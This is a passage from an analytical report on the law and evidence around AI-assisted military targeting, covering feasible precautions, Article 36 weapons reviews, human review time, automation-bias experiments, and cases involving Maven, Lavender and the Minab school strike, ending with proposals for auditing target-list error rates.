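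Under Wolf's reading of "feasible", a force must take a precaution if the humanitarian benefit outweighs the military disadvantage. Suppose a better set of features would halve the number of wrong names but delay the use of the software by a month. It would remove 100 mistakes from a list of 1,000 names that had 200, but only five from a list that had ten. The law might then require the force to accept the delay in the first case but not in the second.

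The treaty definition supports part of this. Under it, commanders must consider both humanitarian and military concerns, which explains why a patrol under fire needn't do everything that a headquarters can. But "practicable" could also require a force to carry out any check it can manage without defeating the purpose of the operation. On that reading, the force might have to accept the month's delay in both cases. Wolf's version also lets the force decide how many civilian lives would justify a month's delay, even though it has an obvious interest in the answer.

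Two qualifications limit what his version permits. First, he writes that the comparison doesn't follow the rule of proportionality, under which an attack is unlawful only if the expected civilian harm is excessive. Second, even when a precaution isn't feasible, the attack must still meet the minimum standards of distinction and proportionality, so a force can't declare every check too burdensome and then attack people it knows almost nothing about.

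Dorsey (2025) holds in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* that attackers must exhaust the duties of care and precaution before and during any assessment of proportionality. If so, a commander can't skip a feasible check just because the expected number of civilian deaths would be acceptable.

### Can a force make itself too busy to check?

Wolf counts it as a military disadvantage if operators who spend longer on each name get through fewer names. Software can greatly increase this disadvantage by nominating more people. Suppose ten analysts each work eight hours a day and together receive 40 nominations a day. They can spend two hours on each. If a new system sends them 4,800 a day, they have one minute for each. If they still spent two hours on each name, 4,760 names would go unexamined every day. A commander who regards those names as lost opportunities will conclude that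 a two-hour check is no longer feasible.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) rejects this reasoning. It accepts that what is feasible depends on the circumstances, but says that "feasible" is "not infinitely elastic". It argues that a force that chooses a method that leaves too little time for verification can't use the lack of time as an excuse. One of its examples of speed is ASGARD, a prototype targeting system that the British army tried in Estonia in 2025. The army presented it as a way to cut the targeting process from hours or days to minutes, though no enemy had forced it to work that fast.

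Human Rights Watch cites an academic article for this principle, not a court ruling, and the principle needs a limit. Attackers always choose their own pace to some extent. A commander who launches an offensive puts soldiers in places where they have seconds to decide, and it would be strange to ignore this when judging their actions. It seems better to ask what a delay would cause. If a rocket crew is about to fire, the enemy has imposed the deadline, but if a delay would only leave the 3,000th man on the list for a few more days, the time pressure comes from the length of the list.

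Wolf's own stages lead to a similar conclusion. The duty to verify also covers the choice of method, so a force must first justify adopting a system that leaves a minute to check each name. It could train more analysts, or raise the cut-off so that fewer names reach them. The argument from lost opportunities is also weaker than it sounds, because the force doesn't know how many of the 4,760 names are opportunities until someone checks them.

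The ICRC holds that a human must determine whether an attack is lawful, and must consider all the information reasonably available, including the software's output. Someone who relies on the output alone is in effect a "human rubber stamp". This position sets no minimum time for a check, but it rules out a pace that leaves no time to look at anything except the output. The ICRC also accepts that these tools can speed up the analysis of information and help to protect civilians.

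### Do better tools raise the standard?

Quéguiner argues that a state must use the best surveillance equipment and most precise weapons it has when this is practically possible, though it doesn't have to buy better ones. Some lawyers object that the law would then be stricter for rich armies than for poor ones. He replies that the word "feasible" already makes the standard depend on each side's means, and that civilians shouldn't lose protection because the other side is badly equipped. He also doesn't expect the duty to discourage states from developing precise weapons, since they want them mainly for military reasons.

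The same argument applies to software. An armed force that can search the records of two million people for signs of membership can presumably also search them for signs that a man is a nurse, or that he has given his phone to his brother. Once the system exists, the second search may take little extra work, so even on Wolf's reading it would be hard to call infeasible. The ICRC suggests building tools specifically to protect civilians, for instance by tracking where they are and recognising the emblems on hospitals.

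Testing also changes what counts as an honest mistake. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal wrote that precautions that have worked in a very high percentage of cases aren't proved inadequate by a few failures. Quéguiner adds that a force whose precautions have repeatedly failed must change them. If a force tests its software before the first strike and finds that one name in ten is wrong, it can't treat those mistakes as a surprise, and the value of any further check depends on whether it finds the wrong names.

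### Does the software itself need a legal review?

Verification concerns particular attacks, while Article 36 of the Protocol applies earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The Protocol doesn't define "weapon", "means" or "method", and Klonowska (2020), in *Article 36*, notes that this leaves it unclear whether decision-support systems need a review. A post on the ICRC's blog (2022) proposes reviewing "technologies of warfare" more broadly, because software that isn't a weapon can change an army's capabilities as much as a new weapon can.

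Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, reaches a similar conclusion from the existing wording of Article 36. He adopts a common definition of a "means" of warfare as equipment that isn't a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. This definition excludes software that maps terrain but includes Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?" because they help people find targets, even if a human makes the final decision. The ICRC also wants states to review decision-making software that affects how they use weapons.

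This reading would not bind the two countries whose systems are best known. The United States doesn't regard Article 36 as customary law. It reviews weapons as a matter of policy, and that policy covers only "weapons or weapon systems", so a program that produces a list of names could escape review unless it is an integral part of a weapon. Israel calls legal review "the best instrument" for ensuring that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but doesn't say that customary law requires it. The Protocol has more than 170 parties, but Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons.

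He finds another basis in the Geneva Conventions, which require states to "ensure respect" for the law of war. In his view, a state can't do that without reviewing new means of warfare before it uses them. This duty would bind the United States and Israel too, although it is narrower than Article 36, which also applies while a state is still developing the technology.

A review is only as reliable as the tests behind it. Human Rights Watch warns that armed forces are adopting these systems faster than anyone can test them, and that data from one war may be a poor guide to another. Buchan says that good test results may be more the result of luck than of design if nobody can explain why the software produced them. He argues that technical experts should have to satisfy the reviewers, and that the reviewers should otherwise restrict the system's use or reject it.

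States must also decide when a changed system counts as new. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their time in service, while Buchan would require another review only after a material change. Retraining a scoring system to find a different class of people would surely be a material change. Lowering its cut-off is a less obvious case because the program stays the same, but in the example above it raised the share of wrong names from 1 to 10 per cent.

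Reviewers could avoid that argument by approving the software only for nominations above a stated cut-off, in a population on which the force has tested it, and with a specified check by an operator. Officers would then have to go back to the lawyers before loosening the standard on a day with few targets. But states usually keep their reviews secret, so outsiders can't tell whether any state has imposed such conditions.

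## How much review time does a human check need?

No treaty sets a minimum time for examining a target nomination. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't set one either, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive doesn't cover software that recommends targets. Reported times range from seconds to months, but they often measure different things.

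### The slowest and fastest checks on record

The slowest well-documented review process is American. A Pentagon task force studied operations against named people in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, and The Intercept published its leaked slides as *Small Footprint Operations 2/13* (2015), part of the "Drone Papers". The task force had timings for 24 proposals sent up to the president. Officials had approved ten, rejected four and not yet decided on the other ten. The approvals took 79 days on average, or 58 without the slowest one, and more than half took 36 days or less. Intelligence work on the man had lasted a median of 4.8 years before the review, and meeting the conditions for a strike took a median of about seven months after approval.

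Klein (2015), in *A Response to the “Drone Papers”*, finds these figures reassuring. He points out that the slides are an internal assessment, written from the viewpoint of operators who saw the approval process as an obstacle, and so were not meant to advertise its rigour. He also cites the four rejections among 24 proposals. Excluding the ten undecided cases strengthens his argument, because officials rejected four of the 14 proposals they decided, or 29 per cent.

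But a file that spends 79 days passing between offices isn't being examined the whole time, and the slides don't record how many hours anyone spent reading it. A long review also can't make weak sources reliable. Signals intelligence, often from foreign partners, supplied 57 per cent of the references in the target files, and those partners may have had their own reasons for wanting a man dead.

The task force had 60 days to strike a target after the president approved it. A former special operations officer told The Intercept, for *The Kill Chain*, that analysts had to rebuild the case from the beginning if the deadline passed, which could create pressure to shoot before then. The deadline made officials look at the evidence again, but it may also have weakened the last check before a strike.

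That last check took hours. According to the slides, operators in Yemen identified the voice of a man they called Objective Rhodes at 07:13 on 3 July 2012. By 09:08 they had linked him to a vehicle and declared near certainty, and they struck at 12:51. They could work this fast because they only had to confirm his identity. In January 2009, Yemeni intelligence had described his role in al-Qaeda, and American lawyers had ruled on his case in 2010.

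Software has since reduced the labour that goes into each target. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that a US Army corps using Maven did with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. If both teams handled the same number of targets, each target received a hundredth of the human work. Some of the work eliminated may have been moving data between systems, so the comparison doesn't establish that anyone spent less time on judgment. The average of one target every 86 seconds in the first day of the Iran campaign doesn't establish that either.

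The shortest reported check is the Israeli officer's 20 seconds per name. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think that the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had accepted. But the checks could have been that short even if the second claim is right, because a commander who is satisfied with a list's average accuracy has little reason to require a longer look at each name.

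### What longer checks would cost

Lavender's list reportedly reached 37,000 names at its peak. The table assumes that each analyst spends eight hours a day on nothing but review.

| Time per name | Total | Analysts needed to finish in two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 2 |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 hours | 28 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | about 165 |
| 2 hours | 74,000 hours | about 660 |

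A half-hour check takes 90 times as long as a 20-second one. Finding 165 trained analysts in the first weeks of a war would be hard, but an army doesn't have to review the whole list before it attacks anyone on it. The daily workload depends on how many people the army chooses to attack. If it attacked 100 people on the list a day, half an hour on each would take 50 hours, a day's work for six or seven analysts.

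What the extra time buys depends on the detection rate. If a share w of the names is wrong, and reviewers catch a share d of those without rejecting any real targets, the wrong-nomination share falls to

w(1 − d) / (1 − wd).

If 10 per cent of the names on a list are wrong and analysts catch half of the errors, about 5.3 per cent of the remaining names are wrong. If they catch 90 per cent of the errors, the figure is about 1.1 per cent. On a list that starts with 37,000 names, 1,850 people would remain wrongly listed in the first case and 370 in the second. If half an hour per name were enough to catch 90 per cent of the errors, analysts would spend about five and a half hours for each person they took off the list.

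Nobody knows whether half an hour would be enough. A detection rate can mislead on its own. An officer who rejected names by tossing a coin would catch half the mistakes but also reject half the real targets, so 10 per cent of the remaining names would still be wrong.

The number of rejections is more informative, because reviewers can't catch more mistakes than the number of names they reject. If 10 per cent of the names are wrong and reviewers reject only 1 per cent, they catch at most one mistake in ten.

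### Do reviewers defer to the software?

The largest military experiment on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without adequate checking, found the opposite tendency. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, rebuilt the interface of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants were strongly averse to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the system's output reduced the aversion. These results conflict with the automation bias that critics of short checks often assume.

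Researchers writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), apparently about the same work, report that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no automation bias but warn that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The result is good evidence that soldiers don't approve whatever a computer proposes, but weaker evidence that they would notice when it names the wrong person. A soldier who distrusts software may approve fewer strikes of every kind without getting better at telling a fighter from a teacher. If explanations lead him to approve more, that is an improvement only when the recommendations are right.

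Kahn and colleagues did measure mistakes, by asking 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to decide within seven or ten seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadets then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, some of it deliberately wrong, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Among the trials in which the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

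The 44 per cent of trials in which cadets reportedly rejected correct advice seems to include cases where they had the right answer from the start and had nothing to change. The cadets made 1,180 easy identifications, of which about four in nine, or 524, should have come with AI advice. The analysis covers 516 trials, nearly all of those 524, so it seems to have kept the cases where cadets were already right. The figure therefore probably doesn't show a serious distrust of machines.

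Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of trials, against 4.6). Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. Deferring to a tested adviser is sensible if the testing was good, but an officer who hears that a target list is 90 per cent accurate may still defer to it after someone has lowered the cut-off score and the figure no longer holds.

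Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference. Participants saw a series of images, each shown for 0.65 seconds and marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember which mark it had carried. After they answered, a robot gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, the 135 participants in the first experiment reversed their answers in 58 per cent of cases, and the 423 in the second did so in 67 per cent. Accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second.

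These participants were students and online volunteers, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task doesn't resemble real targeting. The participants could think for as long as they liked but had only a fading memory to rely on, whereas the cadets had seconds but could compare features with a guide. The experiments differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive, but it suggests that unlimited time is of little use to a reviewer who has nothing to check.

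Human advice can be just as influential. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work with a robot or a human adviser for three months, then asked them how they would trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. About half changed their answer after the adviser recommended minimising total deaths (49 per cent with the robot and 48 per cent with the human). When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again. The study tested judgements about values rather than the identification of targets, but its results are a reason to worry about any review in which the officer hears only the case for attacking.

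Studies outside the military are also divided. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine that found automation bias and four that didn't. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that resembled their own work. Many of the studies that found it used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. They are therefore poor stand-ins for a careful intelligence analyst, but perhaps reasonable ones for an officer under orders to get through a list.

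### Does more time reduce deference?

Time pressure sometimes makes people rely more on software, but not consistently. In theory, it does this by adding to their mental load. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports greater reliance when people compare photographs under time pressure. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, notes that earlier results conflict. Some studies found that people in a hurry relied on automation more, and others found that they relied on it less, so the effect may depend on the task.

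Whether people see the AI's prediction before or after making their own decision may explain part of the conflict. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) compares two experiments. In one, participants saw the AI's prediction first, and more time helped them move away from wrong predictions. In the other, they made their own decision first, and more time made them more willing to accept the AI's advice. In both, people in a hurry tended to stay with whatever came first. An officer who sees a target nomination first and has 20 seconds to review it will therefore probably accept it. This suggests letting the analyst read the file and record a view before seeing the score.

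Caring more about the outcome doesn't reliably help either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake thought for longer but tended to defer more to wrong advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), by contrast, participants who could earn money for accuracy overrode the AI more often, but they were still less willing to admit ignorance than people who had no AI advice. That is a particular problem in targeting, because the doubt rule protects a person only if somebody is prepared to say that his status is in doubt.

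The time a check needs also depends on what it involves. Without a time limit, people typically take five or six seconds to decide whether two photographs show the same face, according to earlier work cited in the face-matching study. So 20 seconds could be plenty for comparing a man on a video with his picture, but it isn't enough to read his intercepted calls, look for another explanation and ask an analyst where the information came from.

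### What a reviewer needs besides time

Human Rights Watch lists training, information and procedures alongside time as conditions for real judgment. The most important information is independent evidence that could prove the nomination wrong. A reviewer who suspects that the software has mistaken a phone repairer for a courier needs to find out what the man does for a living, and another map of his journeys won't show that.

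The reviewer also needs the records behind the score. If the six calls that made a man look suspicious came from a phone he had given to his brother, the reviewer has to be able to see the calls and the date he gave the phone away. A list of the features that contributed most may show how the software produced the score without revealing that one of its inputs is false.

The reviewer must also be able to refuse. The slide on American strikes gave the rule as "One Disagrees = STOP". Those who could object included an ambassador and a CIA station chief, who did not work for the commander who wanted the strike. A junior officer who can approve a name with one click but must justify every rejection to his superior has a strong reason not to refuse, even if he has the formal authority to do so.

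A quota can make review ineffective, however much time and evidence the reviewer has. Suppose an officer receives 110 names and must forward 100. He can reject at most ten, so if 33 of the names are wrong, he can catch no more than about 30 per cent of the mistakes. A superior who shouts for more targets imposes much the same limit, even without stating a number.

An army that extends shifts to get more hours of review may make its reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of people watching for undersea threats, found that tired operators became more confident in their false alarms. Automatic cues didn't improve detection when the operators were alert.

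### When waiting costs lives

Commanders can reasonably object that a fighter who stays alive while an analyst reads his file may kill someone, and that the analyst could be looking for an ambush instead. The American slides give some idea of the drawbacks of a demanding process. Of 14 people on the approved list on 1 January 2012, 11 were still there when the study period ended. The study attributed this to long flights, too few drones, and difficulty in identifying the men and avoiding civilians. Slow approval wasn't the main reason, since these men were already approved, but the strict standard partly explains the difficulty in identifying them and avoiding civilians. Some of the 11 may have gone on to organise attacks.

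Whether a check is worth the delay depends on how many real targets escape because of it. Suppose a list has 100 names, ten of them wrong, and a review catches nine of the ten. If the force regards a mistaken killing as three times as bad as hitting a real target is good, saving those nine people counts for as much as 27 successful strikes, so the review is worthwhile unless the delay lets more than 27 of the 90 real targets escape. That limit falls to nine if a mistaken killing is only as bad as a hit is good, and rises to 81 if it is nine times as bad.

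A half-hour delay could easily cause a loss that large if the targets are rocket crews who will fire and disperse within minutes, but it is hard to see how it could if they are men asleep at home who will be there again tomorrow. Even a man who disappears usually isn't lost for good, so counting him as a full loss favours the commander.

Even when delay is dangerous, a faster decision doesn't necessarily save lives, because haste can also cause mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes*, under extreme stress, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that information.

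For lists prepared in advance, the argument from urgency applies to only part of the review. Days or weeks before anyone is ready to attack a man, analysts can examine whether he belongs to an armed group, starting with the most dangerous people on the list. But they can't establish in advance who will be holding his phone or who else will be in the house. In the strike on Rhodes, the operators needed nearly two hours for that kind of check, even after years of work on his file. If an army has done neither check when the alert arrives, most of the time pressure comes from work it postponed. The exception is a person whom the software has only just found and who seems about to attack, because nobody had an earlier chance to examine him.

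## Does software reduce targeting errors, and how could anyone tell?

An army can use the time that software saves to check its targets or to attack more of them. Either choice is safer for civilians if the software's nominations are right more often than those of analysts working without it. People arguing about this comparison usually cite Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme. US forces have used Maven since 2017, but the evidence about it consists of many anecdotes and very few measurements.

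### What Maven does

Drones film far more than analysts can watch, and the Pentagon started Maven to have software search the video. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the two main parts of the current programme. One is a set of computer vision algorithms, which engineers train on large collections of images and video to mark objects such as people and vehicles in new footage. The other is the Maven Smart System, a platform made by Palantir that puts drone video, satellite pictures, radar and written reports on one screen. According to Air Force Times, it also classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans.

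Computer vision detects things such as a truck or a man on foot. Lavender, by the Israeli officers' account, rated how likely a person was to be a militant. Software can correctly identify a truck when nobody knows who is driving it, so Maven's accuracy at recognising objects doesn't measure how often it leads to the wrong person.

The published figures are old, and most are poor. Many come from the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book about the programme. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, recounts that special operators in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it, but later found that it sometimes helped. During one raid an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths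 Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites the same book for an accuracy below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain and at times below 10 per cent.

None of these figures comes with a score for human analysts on the same footage. In 2024, Bloomberg reported such a comparison from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. People there correctly identified a tank about 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, or less than 30 per cent in snow. Computer vision has improved a great deal since then, so the comparison is not a good guide to Maven's performance today.

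The tank test also seems to measure something different from Kraus's figure. It apparently measures the share of real tanks that the software recognised, while "more than half wrong" is the share of the software's marks that were mistaken. A program that recognises 60 per cent of tanks could be right almost every time it marks one, or it could also mark every tractor as a tank.

A tool with many false alarms can still be useful if someone carefully checks each mark. But Kraus also quotes an officer who described quickly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

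### A vehicle outside Barisha

One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a 35-year-old farm labourer named Barakat was on his way home from an olive press with two friends. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

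The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and partly lost the use of his left hand. The military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

In a test of object recognition, this detection would count as a success because there was a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the commander's mistake was judging the men in it to be a threat. But he could make that mistake only because the software had shown him the vehicle. With better detection, soldiers have to make decisions about more strangers, and if their judgment doesn't improve, they will attack more people by mistake.

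### Before and after Maven in Somalia

Maven reached an American base in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm from airstrikes, had been tracking alleged US strikes there. In November 2026 it and The Intercept published a comparison of the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the figures, from which the deaths per strike follow:

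| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

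Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The administration loosened the near-certainty rules for strikes there, allowed officers lower in the chain of command to approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. Looser rules alone could have produced both more strikes and more deaths per strike. Since they came in at almost the same time as Maven, no before-and-after comparison can separate their effects from Maven's.

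Two other points weaken the link. If operators disconnected the first version, the "after" column includes a period of unknown length when nobody was using Maven. The rise in the rate could also be due to chance. The table's fractions correspond to about 9 harmful strikes out of 64 before and about 31 out of 153 after. A gap that large would occur more than a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

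The title of The Intercept's version of the article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate but could lead readers to infer that AI caused the rise. The text is more careful, naming the other changes and calling it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from a large enough sample, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. It also concludes that there is no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate. That is fair, but the same data could not have revealed an improvement either, because additional deaths under the looser rules might have hidden any reduction due to Maven.

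It would be better to compare strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules, but the military may not have the records to do so. In February 2024 an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official said at the time that the military had used AI in the strikes, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi. When Airwars (2026) and The Independent asked about the case, a spokesperson replied that the US military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular strikes. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law, said in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* that a state has a responsibility to know. Unless each strike's file records which software contributed to it, the military can't find out whether the software helps.

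### The school in Minab

The 2026 war with Iran made it even harder to compare strikes with and without the software. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US forces had struck 13,000 targets by the end of the first month. Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of the campaign's strikes. That leaves hardly any strikes without it for comparison. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the military was using such systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

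On 28 February, the first day of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children. The county prosecutor put the total at 156. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that highly accurate guided weapons had hit the school. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the building was on the American target list, so the missiles apparently hit the target planners had chosen.

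The mistake was about a building, and nobody had to judge whether a particular person belonged to an armed group, so the case can't be used to estimate how many names on a list of people are wrong. It is still the best-documented example of a wrong entry passing several checks in a force that used Maven.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite pictures, which found that a wall appeared between them at some point from 2013 to 2016. The US database still listed the building as part of the base, so the entry was out of date by about a decade or more. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed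 the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Chinese broadcaster CCTV (2026) reports these details in its summary of an American news report that September.

Several people could have caught the error. According to Just Security, the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the data and officers at Central Command turned them into coordinates, reportedly without comparing them with current imagery. The Pentagon's platform for preparing targets contained warnings to verify old entries again. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored these warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Analysts had not finished updating the entries before the attack began. Former military officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans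 — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that human reviewers would normally also have looked over the target in the last day or two before the strike. If they had noticed something odd, they could have asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new pictures, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

Accounts of the software's role have shifted. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause of the strike and that human error was probably to blame. Albergotti's sources agreed, and thought the compound had probably come from a list people had compiled over decades. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, by contrast, describes a preliminary assessment that the school was on an AI-generated list that humans had not adequately supervised.

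In September, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unreleased internal review. According to the summary by Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, investigators blamed an overreliance on AI, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staffing cuts. CCTV adds that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

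These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Even software that doesn't propose a target can contribute to a mistake if people skip a check because they believe the software has already done it. The experiments on automation bias tested whether people accept a wrong answer from a machine, so they would not detect this kind of reliance. If CNN's sources are right too, one system warned about old data and officials overrode it, while some staff relied on Maven for a warning it didn't give.

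Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the original error, since a closer look at the satellite pictures or an internet search could have revealed the school. This is plausible, because the school had its own website and computers are well suited to comparing two pictures of the same place. But one of CNN's sources said that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes and that its findings never reached the database. Better detection would not have saved anyone unless somebody had also connected the two systems or read the tool's output.

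### Whose count of the dead?

People usually judge whether targeting has improved by the number of civilians killed, but armed forces and outside investigators often disagree widely about that number. By February 2020 the US military's Africa Command had acknowledged two civilian casualties in Somalia after more than a decade of operations. The Intercept (2020) reported that Airwars' upper estimate was nearly 140 deaths. A later tally in Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* put the number at 91 to 167, while US forces accepted five.

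The gap was similar in northern Iraq. Just Security recounts that the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated more than 100 coalition airstrikes from 2016 and 2017 and found that one in five had killed civilians. That was over 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged, which works out at less than one strike in 150. If the coalition had used its own figures to judge a new targeting tool, it would have seen little room for improvement.

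A strike in Somalia on 2 August 2018 shows how such differences arise. Africa Command announced that it had killed four terrorists and no civilians, and it later dismissed allegations of civilian deaths as not credible. Amnesty International interviewed seven people, including witnesses, people who had seen the bodies and some who knew the victims, and reached the opposite conclusion, according to The Intercept (2019). Video from above rarely establishes who the dead were, while relatives may not know that a man had joined an armed group, or may not want to say so. Ground investigators at least collect evidence that the attacker didn't have when it chose the target.

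An inquiry that acknowledges deaths may still reveal little about accuracy. The two casualties that Africa Command acknowledged were a woman and her child, whom it killed near El Buur in April 2018. The Intercept (2023) published the findings of the command's investigators, who concluded that the force had followed standard procedures. That conclusion doesn't show how often following those procedures results in strikes on the wrong people.

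Official counts can also rise sharply once a government investigates more closely. In August 2026 the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen the year before had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Those two strikes account for nearly all of the 153 civilian deaths it acknowledged for 2025. When a couple of strikes cause most of the recorded deaths, deaths per strike can double or halve from one year to the next without any change in how well a force identifies its targets.

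Death counts, even undisputed ones, are a poor measure of wrong nominations. A strike on a correctly identified man can kill his whole family, as has happened in Gaza. If a force bombs the wrong building while it is empty, nobody dies and the mistake may never be discovered.

### Measuring the mistakes directly

A force could learn more by checking a random sample of nominations before it attacks anyone. Suppose auditors check 300 names from a list and find no mistakes. If a share p of the nominations were wrong, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1 per cent this is about 0.05, so the auditors can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the list is wrong. On a list of 37,000 names, that could still be up to about 370 people.

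Suppose analysts check a sample of 300 names and find 30 mistakes, or 10 per cent. The standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 300), or about 1.7 percentage points, and the 95 per cent range extends about twice that far each way, from about 7 to 13 per cent. (More exact methods put the top nearer 14.) Halving the width of the range would take four times as many names. At two hours a name, checking 300 would take ten analysts about eight days, which is little work for an army that plans to use the list for months.

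The sums depend on the auditors knowing the right answer, which is the hard part. They need evidence that the software didn't use. If 20 of the 30 mistakes came from phones that had changed hands, auditors who rely on the same phone records will miss all 20 and report an error rate of about 3 per cent. Independent evidence about a person might come from captured membership rolls or from informants unconnected to the original report. Some names will stay uncertain, and the auditors should report them separately instead of counting them as correct.

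The auditors also shouldn't know what the software concluded, since seeing the score first could sway them. Whoever prepares their list can hide this by removing the scores and mixing names that the software chose with names that analysts chose without it and names that nobody chose. The names that nobody chose are needed to estimate the miss rate. In the invented town of 1,000 residents, the system passed over 875 people, of whom 20 were members of the armed group. A random sample of 300 of those 875 people would include about seven members.

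Records of rejected nominations are just as important, but an army in a hurry has little reason to keep them. Suppose an audit finds that 5 per cent of the approved names are wrong. The software's nominations may have had the same error rate, with the reviewers making no difference. Or 20 per cent of the nominations may have been wrong, and the reviewers may have caught about four in five of the mistakes. Auditors couldn't distinguish these cases from the approved list alone. A commander who saw only that list might decide that the reviewers were unnecessary, and in the second case removing them would raise the share of wrong names from 5 to 20 per cent.

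A force can also test its reviewers by secretly adding files on known civilians to their queue and removing them before anyone could act on them. If reviewers reject 20 out of 50 such files, their detection rate is about 40 per cent, though with so few files the true rate could be anywhere from the high twenties to the mid-fifties. Reviewers would have to see these files during ordinary shifts, because people tend to read more carefully when they know they are being tested.

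### What would show an improvement?

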